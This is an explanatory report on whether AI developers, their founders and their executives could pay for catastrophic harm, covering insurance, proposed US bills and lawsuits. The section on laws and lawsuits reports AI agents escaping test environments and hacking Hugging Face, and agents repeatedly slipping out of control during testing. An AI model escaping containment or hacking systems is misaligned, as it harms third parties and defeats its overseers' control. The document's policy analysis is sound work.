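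The table shows how much of their losses victims could recover from $237 billion.

| Total harm | Victims receive all the cash they need | Victims share the cash with suppliers owed $450 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100% | 100% |
| $100 billion | 100% | 43% |
| $10 trillion | 2.4% | 2.3% |

Anthropic could pay for $1 billion of harm without going bankrupt, so suppliers' claims don't affect the first row. In the second row, it would owe $550 billion in total and could pay 43 cents per dollar. It could probably pay more, because suppliers could rent the computers to someone else and claim only what they lost. So whether Anthropic is judgement-proof at $100 billion depends mostly on whether its business survives the accident. At $10 trillion, it is judgement-proof on any assumption.

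### Why the market value is not available to victims

Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of their first day of trading, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Victims of a disaster could not collect that sum, because it depends on the profits investors expect, and after a disaster they might expect none. A healthy company can sell new shares to pay a large court award, but one that had just caused a catastrophe would find few buyers. Anthropic's models might also be worth little if a government banned their use, and the company rents much of the computing equipment it runs them on.

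The market value still matters for deterrence. In the earlier example, a disaster that causes $1 trillion of harm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. If it would bankrupt Anthropic, its shareholders stand to lose $1.3 trillion, so preventing it is worth about $1.3 billion to them, more than the $1 billion of expected harm. They would therefore pay for the $50 million safety measure that the $20 billion developer would skip.

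Shareholders would lose no more in a $10 trillion disaster, although the expected harm would be ten times as large. Suppose delaying a model's release would remove the danger but cost 0.5% of the company's value, or $6.5 billion. The delay would prevent $10 billion of expected harm but protect only $1.3 billion of the shareholders' money, so they would prefer to release the model.

Most of the shareholders' loss would occur even if nobody sued, because customers would leave and regulators might close the company. Anthropic therefore already has a strong reason to avoid ruin, and liability for damages may add little. Liability adds more incentive to prevent accidents that cause perhaps $1 billion to $100 billion in damage, which the company could survive and would have to pay for.

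### OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX

OpenAI's finances are harder to judge because it filed confidentially for a share listing in June 2026 (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026). The Paypers reports that OpenAI told investors its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, and that it was seeking new funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. We can't tell from either figure how much cash it holds or how much it owes.

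Google is probably the developer best able to pay. At the end of June 2026, Google and the investment company Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with more cash than Anthropic, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). But Google is also spending heavily, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions Google's plan to raise $80 billion for AI infrastructure.

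The same ranking implies that Meta and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had less cash than Anthropic. SpaceX had just raised most of the $85.7 billion total from its June listing (Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). But victims could collect more from either company than its cash. An AI accident might destroy Anthropic's whole business, but people would still use Meta's social networks and SpaceX's satellites, and creditors could claim the profits. If the AI business is a separate subsidiary, victims would first have to show that the parent was liable, which *Bestfoods* made harder in cases about polluted sites.

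No developer could pay for $10 trillion of harm. When harm is heavy-tailed, the uncovered share also falls slowly as a firm's wealth grows. With a tail index of 1.1, the earlier formula gives an uncovered share of 36% for a firm with $10 billion and 26% for one with $237 billion. If the index is 0.7 and no accident can cost more than $100 trillion, the shares are 94% and 84%.

Anthropic's large investors could pay for more of the harm if the law made them liable. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Amazon has capped its stake at 12%. If a $1 trillion disaster used up Anthropic's $237 billion, a shareholder with 12% would owe about $92 billion of the remaining $763 billion under unlimited pro rata liability.

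### What the founders could still lose

Anthropic's seven founders control the company through a single special share. It carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders but gives them no right to profits, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). An independent trust elects most of the board. The founders' wealth comes from ordinary shares. Each founder has about 232 to 245 million of them, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Anthropic идет на биржу* (2026). At the offer price, each holding was worth $19 billion to $20 billion.

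A founder would lose nearly all of that if a catastrophe destroyed the company, even without personal liability. Personal liability adds only the property a founder holds elsewhere. The founders sold about 23.6 million shares in the offering for almost $2 billion before tax, an average of roughly $280 million per founder, and they may own other assets. The proceeds would pay for about 2% of a $100 billion disaster and 0.02% of a $10 trillion one.

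Whether personal liability could change a founder's decisions depends on how much the founder fears ruin. Suppose a founder has $19.8 billion in shares and $280 million in cash, and faces a 1% chance of a catastrophe that makes the shares worthless. Personal liability would then also take all but $100,000 of the cash. The table shows the most the founder would pay to eliminate the risk of catastrophe.

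| Founder | Limited liability | Personal liability |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | $198 million | $201 million |
| Logarithmic utility | $840 million | $2.3 billion |

Personal liability hardly changes what the risk-neutral founder would pay, because it increases the possible loss by only 1.4%, but it nearly triples what the cautious founder would pay, to $2.3 billion. If the cautious founder could keep $10 million out of reach in a trust, that amount would fall to about $1.5 billion. The calculation assumes that logarithmic utility describes people this rich, which nobody has tested.

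Founders could gain much more from success than the cash they have at stake. When the share price rose from $83 to $97.17 on the first day of trading, each founder's holding gained more than $3 billion. A founder who expects a new model to have a similar effect has a strong reason to release it.

Personal liability will add more to what the founders could lose as they sell shares and buy other investments. Early shareholders usually have to agree not to sell for some time after a listing. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) counts about 23 dates or events that could release some of Anthropic's shares from this restriction. A founder who had moved half of their fortune into other companies would keep that half if Anthropic failed, unless they were personally liable.

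An indemnity from Anthropic would be worth little after a $10 trillion disaster. At the 2.3% recovery rate in the earlier table, a founder who had lost $280 million would get back about $6 million.

### Employees' savings

thezvi gives Anthropic's headcount as about 5,300. Many of these people are now millionaires on paper, but an engineer with $3 million in shares might have only $300,000 elsewhere. That engineer is judgement-proof for any harm above $300,000, which is 0.03% of a $1 billion accident. If every employee had that much and lost all of it, victims would receive $1.6 billion, less than the seven founders made by selling a little over 1% of their shares.

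Employees' shares already work like a limited form of personal liability, because an engineer with $3 million in shares loses that money if a catastrophe ruins the company. The shares may also discourage the engineer from reporting a danger to a regulator or journalist, since bad news would lower the share price.

### How much insurance developers have

Insurance could pay for harm that a company cannot, but developers seem to have very little of it. OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for new AI risks in 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. That would pay for 30% of a $1 billion accident, 0.3% of a $100 billion one and 0.003% of a $10 trillion one. The actual cover may be smaller, since *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* cites another person familiar with the policy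 who said the figure was much lower.

OpenAI was therefore considering self-insurance, or setting aside some of the money it had raised from investors to pay future claims. Anthropic was already using its own funds for part of a $1.5 billion settlement with authors. Semafor compares these difficulties with the early years of cyber insurance. Self-insurance ensures that some cash is available when a claim arrives, but it doesn't increase the company's total assets. It also doesn't give an outsider a reason to check whether the company is being careful.

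Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that it might be unable to insure itself against some AI liabilities. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the company's warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of in such filings, but Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, also said the industry did not yet have enough capacity for companies that provide AI models. He was most worried about one mistake that causes many losses at once.

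Insurers worry about losses that hit many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. If the losses are independent, it can expect about ten claims, or $100 million, and will rarely have more than 20. If all 1,000 rely on the same AI model and a single flaw would cause all their losses together, the expected cost is still $100 million, but there is a 1% chance of a $10 billion bill. The insurer would have to keep far more money in reserve and charge its customers for it.

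### Exclusions and specialist policies

Many older insurance policies do not mention AI, so they may cover harm from it by default. Insurers are now ending this default coverage. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes a wave of standard clauses that exclude AI losses, and recommends that American insurance regulators step in before insurers turn them into a second generation of policy forms. But some insurers have started to sell policies specifically for AI.

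According to National Law Review, cyber insurance developed in the same way. Insurers discovered that ordinary policies implicitly covered hacking, excluded it, and then sold separate cover. The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance research group, surveyed 600 people who help buy insurance for businesses. More than 90% saw a need for cover against the risks of generative AI, and two-thirds were willing to pay more for it. But most of these businesses presumably use AI rather than develop it. Insurers can much more easily sell a policy to a bank whose chatbot might give a customer bad advice than to a developer whose model could help someone start a pandemic.

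The exclusions could make personal liability harsher without any change in the law. If a developer went bankrupt and its D&O policy excluded claims about AI, its directors and officers would have to pay from their own property. National Law Review advises companies to look for such exclusions in both D&O and general liability policies. A founder might respond by taking more care, or by moving property into a trust before anything goes wrong. Outside directors might resign, since they have less to gain from the company's success.

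### Whether insurers would make developers safer

In Shavell's model, insurance can make a firm more careful if the insurer observes its precautions, and less careful if the insurer does not, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers can also refuse to cover reckless customers or make safety tests a condition of the policy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when such efforts outweigh moral hazard. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, but the company did not fund the research.

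Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $10 billion against a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening each year. Ignoring expenses and profit, the premium is $100 million a year. If new safety tests would halve the chance and the insurer can confirm that the developer runs them, the premium falls to $50 million. If the tests cost $30 million a year, the developer saves $20 million a year by running them. If the insurer cannot tell whether the developer runs the tests, the premium stays at $100 million, and the developer saves $30 million a year by skipping them.

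A company that could pay $10 billion itself should find the tests worthwhile even without insurance. Trout argues that being judgement-proof is only one of several things that may stop a company from running them. Founders of young companies may be overconfident or give little thought to dangers that have never materialised. They would have to pay a premium every year, so it could influence those who treat a 1% risk as zero, as some people did in the insurance experiments. A company may also take less care if it expects the government to rescue it.

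Competition for market share also gives developers reason to spend on making models more capable rather than safer, because a developer that falls behind may not survive. Safety research has to be paid for in advance, and rivals benefit from it too. For example, if a $100 million research project would lower the expected losses of each of five developers by $40 million, no developer would pay for it alone. An insurer that covered all five would pay for it, because it would save $200 million. It could also require the same tests from all five, so that none would lose ground to the others by being careful.

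Trout expects insurers to improve safety most where other pressures are weakest. Companies already have a reason to fix faults that harm their customers, who may otherwise leave. That pressure is missing when a catastrophe injures strangers, so liability and insurance have more to add. Trout therefore prefers a single specialised insurer that covers a few major developers against catastrophes and leaves routine accidents to the companies themselves. Ideally it would be a mutual, owned by the developers, so that each would help pay for the others' accidents and have a reason to monitor them. Trout does not expect this to happen unless governments require developers to insure, and would not let a developer meet that requirement solely through an insurer it alone owns.

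The focus on catastrophes makes sense for a company as rich as Anthropic. If it had a $10 billion policy that covered every kind of accident, a $1 billion accident would cost it nothing beyond a higher premium, so it might take less care. The same policy would hardly change its incentive to prevent a $10 trillion disaster, which would bankrupt it with or without insurance. Moral hazard is therefore worst for the moderate accidents that the company could have paid for itself.

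A $10 billion policy would cover only 0.1% of a $10 trillion disaster, so its premium would reflect only a tiny part of the danger. Any tests the insurer required to protect its own $10 billion would also protect everyone else, but it would require only tests whose cost was justified by the $10 billion it could lose. Insurance on that scale could get developers to adopt cheap precautions, but it would not persuade them to accept an expensive delay.

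### The case that insurance weakens caution

Other scholars doubt that insurers act much like regulators. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* sets out their evidence, much of which comes from the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz. Insurers have often failed to control moral hazard or to coordinate with one another, and some have charged too little for dangerous risks to win customers. They have also encouraged customers to avoid liability by filling in checklists or hiding information. Insurers want to reduce the claims they pay, and making an accident harder to prove in court does this just as preventing the accident does.

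Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. In the 2010s, insurers had little history to use in pricing the risk and lost heavily, according to Semafor. They recovered by charging more, covering less and using better data. Higher prices may have encouraged some companies to improve their security, but narrower cover protects the insurer without making anyone safer. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff drew on this experience in a 2025 paper about the limits of using liability and insurance to make AI safe.

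The Texas drilling bonds are a more encouraging example, but insurers there could compare thousands of drillers. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an insurer would have to judge how dangerous a model is largely from information the developer provides, and a developer racing its competitors has reason to make its model look safe.

Better data might help with part of this problem. CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the one used to report aviation safety problems. It would show how often small failures happen, but the nuclear record suggests that minor accidents can become rarer while the tail gets heavier. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests copying an exercise from the American terrorism insurance programme, in which insurers estimate the total losses from an imaginary attack, such as a bomb that destroys much of a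 port. Insurers could do the same for an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down several cloud computing platforms. They could then estimate how large a claim might be, but to set a premium they would also need to know how likely such a claim was.

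## Laws, bills and lawsuits aimed at individuals in AI companies

Because neither a developer's money nor its insurance would cover a catastrophe, some American politicians want to hold the people who run AI companies responsible too. Their proposals multiplied after July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta have since acknowledged break-ins by their own models.

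Most of these ideas are still proposals. By mid-October 2026 Congress had passed no federal AI law, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Any federal bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Prison for failing to stop a hacking agent

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally get into a computer without permission. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the law firm Dickinson Wright, explains why intent is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that some legal experts think a criminal case over the recent break-ins would face an extremely high burden, because nothing suggests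 that developers designed their models to hack.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to close this gap. According to the technology news site MeriTalk, developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place for an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Operators, who run agents that others may have built, would be liable if they knowingly ran one that recklessly caused damage by hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop anyone who commits, attempts or conspires to commit a hacking offence.

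Murphy says the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop responsibly "or face prison time". Whether they would face prison depends on whom prosecutors treat as the developer, because the duties MeriTalk describes fall on developers and operators, with no separate offence for executives. A prosecutor could charge only the company, which cannot go to prison, or also charge a chief executive who had refused to pay for safeguards. The British regime for senior bankers avoids this uncertainty by naming the responsible manager in advance.

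The phrase "had reason to know" sets a low bar for a crime. In a newspaper article two days before the announcement, Hawley had described a higher bar, under which prosecutors could charge companies that *know* their agents are capable of crime (MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). One advantage of the lower bar is that executives could not protect themselves by never asking for hacking test results. Since the July break-in, every frontier developer has had reason to know that agents can hack. But the bill covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that helped someone make a dangerous virus.

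The bill was still pending when Dickinson Wright's article appeared on 9 November.

### Twenty years for building superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Individuals who tried to break or get around the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means the state dissolves the company. Sanders's office compares these penalties to the existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

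This is the only one of the proposals designed mainly to work before anyone is hurt. A prosecutor would not need to show that a catastrophe was foreseeable, which was the main dispute in the Fukushima case. The penalty applies to any person, so an engineer who started a forbidden training run could face the same maximum sentence as the executive who ordered it. Executives need engineers to train a model, and this risk would give those engineers a strong reason to refuse.

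The definition of the crime is much less clear than the penalty. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. Their press release instead describes systems that surpass human intelligence. An AI system that did many office jobs as well as an average employee might be illegal under the summary's definition but not under the press release's.

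*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that the sponsors announced the bill without releasing its full text and that it was unclear how much support they had. A final text could settle the definition.

### Chatbots that help people commit crimes

In Florida, anyone who helps with a crime counts as having committed it. On 8 September 2026 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed applying this principle to those with practical control over an AI system's design, training, deployment or safety settings. *Florida AG Proposes Criminal Liability for AI Chatbots That Aid Crimes* (Nair, 2026) lists the penalties as fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor and suspension of the business. The article's byline seems to belong to an AI system rather than a journalist, so the details may be unreliable.

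Those penalties suit companies better than people. An executive could face prison as an accomplice, but accomplices normally have to intend to help, and a chief executive will rarely know that a particular user is planning a murder. Another part of the proposal, which may matter more in practice, would create criminal and civil liability for failing to fix known loopholes. A company that learned how users were getting attack plans out of its chatbot would then have to close the loophole. Uthmeier's office was still working on the wording with Florida lawmakers in September.

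### The ARCH Act

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a model law for American states that has no force unless a legislature adopts it. The act would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Harm qualifies if it kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, causes more than $1 billion of property damage in a year, or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that the model had acted on its own.

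The Act defines a developer as a "person" that conducts or directs a very large training run and develops or controls the resulting model. It also covers anyone who controls such a developer by managing how it builds, tests or releases its models day to day. The Act does not define "person", but in statutes the word usually includes individuals, and the Act's exemption for individual board members would have little point if it covered only companies.

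A chief executive who approves releases would therefore probably be liable. An outside director probably would not be, nor would a founder who kept a controlling stake but had left daily management. An engineer who runs the training might meet the literal definition, but a court could decide that only the company conducts the run.

This is narrower than the test suggested earlier, which would cover everyone with the power to stop a release. Board members are exempt only if they do not exercise managerial authority, so a cautious director might stay out of safety decisions.

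The people the rule covers are jointly and severally liable, so victims could demand the full amount from the chief executive alone. They could do this even if the company had taken every reasonable precaution. But an executive with $100 million could pay at most a tenth of the smallest property loss that counts as catastrophic.

The Act also restricts indemnification by cancelling contracts in which anyone other than a frontier developer promises to cover a developer's liability. The company is a frontier developer, so it could still promise to reimburse its chief executive. Read literally, though, the ban would cancel liability insurance, because an insurer is not a frontier developer and its policy is a promise to indemnify one. The drafters probably did not intend this, since their stated complaint is about contracts that pass liability to the businesses that use AI models. If a court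 did read the ban literally, an executive would have to rely on the company's promise, which would be worth little once a catastrophe had bankrupted the company.

### Bills aimed mainly at companies

The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would let people sue over harmful AI systems as they can over defective products. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* defines a developer as any "person" who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, and "person" includes individuals. This is broader than the description in the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, which says the bill allows claims against companies. Read literally, the bill would make it easier to sue the engineer who wrote the code than the chief executive who decided to release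 it. The reverse would be better for deterrence, because the engineer has less money and less control.

The same bill has an unusual provision for judgement-proof developers, which lets a court hold the deployer (the business that used or supplied the system) liable in place of an insolvent developer. The deployer could then claim the money back from the developer, but an insolvent developer could repay little of it.

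Other bills focus less on individuals. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, still a draft on 7 October (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*), would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The GUARD Act would make it a crime for companies to knowingly offer minors AI companions that produce sexual content (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors*). Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, if a judge agreed. The government could then act before the harm occurred, but against the model rather than the people who built it.

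An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead protect developers from lawsuits over critical harms, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage, if they did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), OpenAI supports the bill, which was still under consideration in April.

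Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about. A developer that was merely careless would therefore owe nothing under SB 3444, however rich it was, and the uncovered share of the harm would be 100%. If the protection did not extend to executives, victims would also have more reason to sue them personally.

Federal law may displace state rules. Anthropic's draft would override some state AI laws, and so would a discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). SB 3444 would stop applying if Congress passed an overlapping law.

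| Measure | Who is liable | For what | Fault required | Civil or criminal | Can the company reimburse an individual? | Applies before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents | Hacking by an agent | Developers: lacked reasonable safeguards despite reason to know of the danger. Operators: knowingly ran an agent that recklessly did damage | Both | Not for prison | Partly, through attempts and court orders |
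| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Any person or company | Building superintelligence or breaking the pause | An attempt is enough | Criminal | Not for prison | Yes |
| Florida proposal | Those with practical control of an AI system | Aiding a crime, or leaving known loopholes open | Unsettled | Both | Unclear | Possibly, for known loopholes |
| ARCH Act | Developers and probably their day-to-day managers | Catastrophic harm | None | Civil | Yes | No |
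| AI LEAD Act | Developers and sometimes deployers | Harm from an AI product | Carelessness, or none if the product was unreasonably dangerous | Civil | Yes | No |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Developers that do not qualify for protection | Critical harm | Recklessness or intent, unless the developer failed to publish reports | Civil | Unclear | No |

### What prison adds, and why it needs more proof

Prison, unlike damages, can punish people regardless of what they own, so executives can't protect themselves by moving assets into a trust or a spouse's bank account. The company can still pay an executive's lawyers or offer a higher salary for accepting the risk.

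Even so, the threat of prison may be weak if it depends on a catastrophe. In the earlier release-or-delay example, the risk-neutral executive with limited liability gains about $794,000 on average by releasing the model at once instead of delaying it for tests. Suppose the executive would go to prison after one in five catastrophes. Delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point, so it lowers the chance of prison by only a tenth of a point. The executive would delay only if staying out of prison were worth at least $794 million to them, nearly eight times their fortune.

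Now suppose that releasing the model without the tests is itself a crime, and one offender in five goes to prison. The executive would delay if avoiding prison were worth about $4 million to them. The sentence and the conviction rate are the same in both cases, but the second threat is 200 times stronger because it does not depend on a rare event.

Criminal courts require stronger proof than civil courts because a wrongful conviction can put someone in prison for years, which the state cannot give back as it could a fine. Under the AI LEAD Act, a victim would have to show only that the claim was more likely true than not, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If the evidence left a one-in-four chance that an executive had never seen the safety team's warning, a civil court could still order damages, but a criminal court should acquit if the charge depended on the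 executive having seen it.

Most crimes also require a guilty state of mind. Experts on a Washington panel warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law, but noted that recklessness is enough under some statutes (Keith (2026), in *Panel*). Legislatures can lower this requirement, as the Park doctrine does for food and drugs, but then risk imprisoning people who behaved reasonably. Making it an offence to skip a required test, for example, reduces the problem, because records can show who signed the release and the court has less need to work out what anyone was thinking.

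Prison sentences, like personal wealth, have an upper limit, so the threat of 20 years in prison is the same whether a disaster kills 100 people or 100 million.

### The case for personal accountability

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that companies should be strictly liable for AI systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal liability in the worst cases. The institute's ARCH Act exempts most board members but makes managers liable even when they have done nothing wrong. Aguirre's proposal would be less likely to punish careful executives, but victims would have to prove an executive's serious fault.

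Other advocates would put duties on engineers. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposes making AI engineering a licensed profession, like medicine, whose members could face malpractice claims. An engineer's savings would pay for almost none of the harm from a large accident, so licensing would work mainly through the threat of losing the licence. Licensing might also help engineers resist managers who want to skip a safety test. A company can easily replace one engineer who refuses, but it would struggle if every licensed engineer had the same duty to refuse. Managers would still need their own duties, because they could overrule an engineer who merely objected.

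Hawley told a Senate hearing that companies would be more careful about how they trained their agents if they knew they would have to pay for what those agents did.

In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, the entrepreneur Giorgos Tsetis (2026) recalls running Nutrafol, a hair-growth supplement company, while knowing that the law could hold its leaders personally responsible for the products' safety. He says this meant looking for dangers that were not on any checklist, making sure that bad news reached the company's leaders, and being willing to delay a product. By contrast, he argues, AI leaders can make billions from decisions that endanger everyone while risking nothing of their own. In late September 2026, several of them signed a voluntary accord at the White House on risk controls, audits and board oversight.

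Tsetis would punish leaders for releasing systems they know to be seriously dangerous, denying resources to their safety teams or ignoring them, or hiding problems from regulators and the public, but not for every failure. Tsetis leaves open whether the liability should be civil or criminal.

This is one executive's account of their own behaviour, in an industry where harm is fairly common and customers complain. It is weak evidence of how people respond to a disaster that has never happened. A rule about known dangers would also not cover leaders who had convinced themselves that a model was safe, as some subjects in the laboratory experiments may have done. Punishing leaders who underfund safety work would cover more of them.

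Tsetis invests in Anthropic and xAI, as the essay discloses. Stricter rules could slow both companies down, which in one way makes the argument more striking. But executive liability would cost an investor much less than the unlimited shareholder liability that Hansmann and Kraakman propose.

### The case against

Opponents worry most about innovation. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the economy. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) says heavy liability would have a chilling effect while the United States is competing with China. It compares Hawley's plan to making a carmaker pay for a robbery because the robbers escaped in one of its cars.

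The comparison works when a person uses an AI system to commit a crime. RedState's example is a group of Chinese hackers who impersonated American officials, and few people would blame the maker of their tools if it had taken reasonable care. The comparison does not work for the Hugging Face break-in, which no human ordered. A security executive whom Tucker interviewed instead compared AI models to a tiger whose owner leaves the cage unlocked, though he was not sure the models were quite that dangerous.

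The worry about innovation is harder to answer. An executive who fears prison may cancel useful products as well as dangerous ones. The New England banking study found no sign of such overcaution, but those bankers risked money rather than their freedom.

Vagueness makes this worse, because executives cannot obey a rule they do not understand, and the most cautious will stay furthest from anything it might prohibit. "Reasonable safeguards" against hacking could mean almost anything until courts have decided some cases, and the two descriptions of superintelligence would permit different products. Civil courts can work out what a vague standard means over many cases, though some awards will be unfair, but under a criminal law someone may go to prison before the courts have settled the meaning.

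Personal liability also risks punishing the wrong person. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The case had some basis, since Vasquez was supposed to be watching the road, but Vasquez had not designed the software or decided how to test it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they only partly control.

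The same could happen at an AI company if the law punished whoever signed the last safety form. Rules based on authority, such as the ARCH Act's test for managers, are less prone to this problem. They may still punish a chief executive for a colleague's decision, but only one the chief executive could have changed.

### Suits that name founders and chief executives

People can sue executives under existing law, which holds individuals liable for wrongs they take part in. In 2024 Megan Garcia filed a lawsuit in Florida against Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after forming an intense attachment to a Character.AI chatbot.

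In May 2025 a federal judge let the product liability claims against the company go ahead. The founders argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them, and the judge postponed ruling on that question so Garcia could gather evidence. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. The case therefore never established whether the founders were personally liable, and outsiders cannot tell whether either of them paid anything.

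The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT, named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant in their suit that August. They allege that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test the model. This matters because it concerns something Altman personally did, and running the company would not normally be enough to make him personally liable.

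Florida's attorney general sued both OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. The state wants a court order that would, among other things, stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures that a third party has approved. Such an order could deter an executive in a way that damages cannot, because an executive who disobeys it can be fined or jailed for contempt of court before any catastrophe happens and regardless of their wealth. But orders against a company usually bind the officers who know about them anyway, so naming Altman may add more publicity than legal force.

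California, by contrast, named no individual when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on 16 November 2026. Its complaint names only OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)), and it is much easier to sue a company over its culture than to sue one person for it. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court has ruled on the claims.

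California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations, the two organisations would owe $400,000 between them, a very small sum for OpenAI. The court could count many more, for example one for each customer who saw a misleading statement about safety. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it operates, and either could cost far more than the penalties.

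The complaint also lists 100 unnamed defendants, or "Does", whom California can identify later. If evidence showed that an executive had overruled a warning about the test environment, the state could try to add that person to the suit.

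## Other remedies for harm that no firm can pay for

Personal liability is one of several ways to make a developer consider harm it could never pay for. Other proposals would make the developer hold more money or insurance, charge it for the risk in advance, make its rivals pay for the harm, or forbid it to release a model without testing.

In the release-or-delay example, a $120 million delay halves the 1% chance of a catastrophe that would bankrupt an $8 billion firm. If the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the delay prevents $500 million of expected harm but saves the firm only $40 million in expected losses. To change the firm's decision, a remedy must make the delay worth at least $80 million more to the firm.

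### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) analyses two rules for people who might cause more harm than they can pay for. One of them, a minimum asset requirement, bars anyone who owns less than a set amount from a dangerous activity. This keeps out the people who would take the least care, but it also keeps out some whose activity is worth more than the harm it risks. The best minimum is always lower than the possible harm, because someone whose assets fall just short of that harm already has almost the right incentives, and excluding them does more damage than good.

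An asset requirement does not make the firms that meet it more careful. A $5 billion minimum would not change the firm's decision, and a $10 billion minimum would stop it from releasing the model even after the tests.

Compulsory insurance can change how much care people take. In Shavell's example, someone with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, they expect to pay $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000. A precaution that lowers the chance of harm from 1% to 0.9% saves the uninsured person $100 on average, but saves the insured person $500 in premiums if the insurer can observe it. When insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement is always better than the best minimum-asset requirement.

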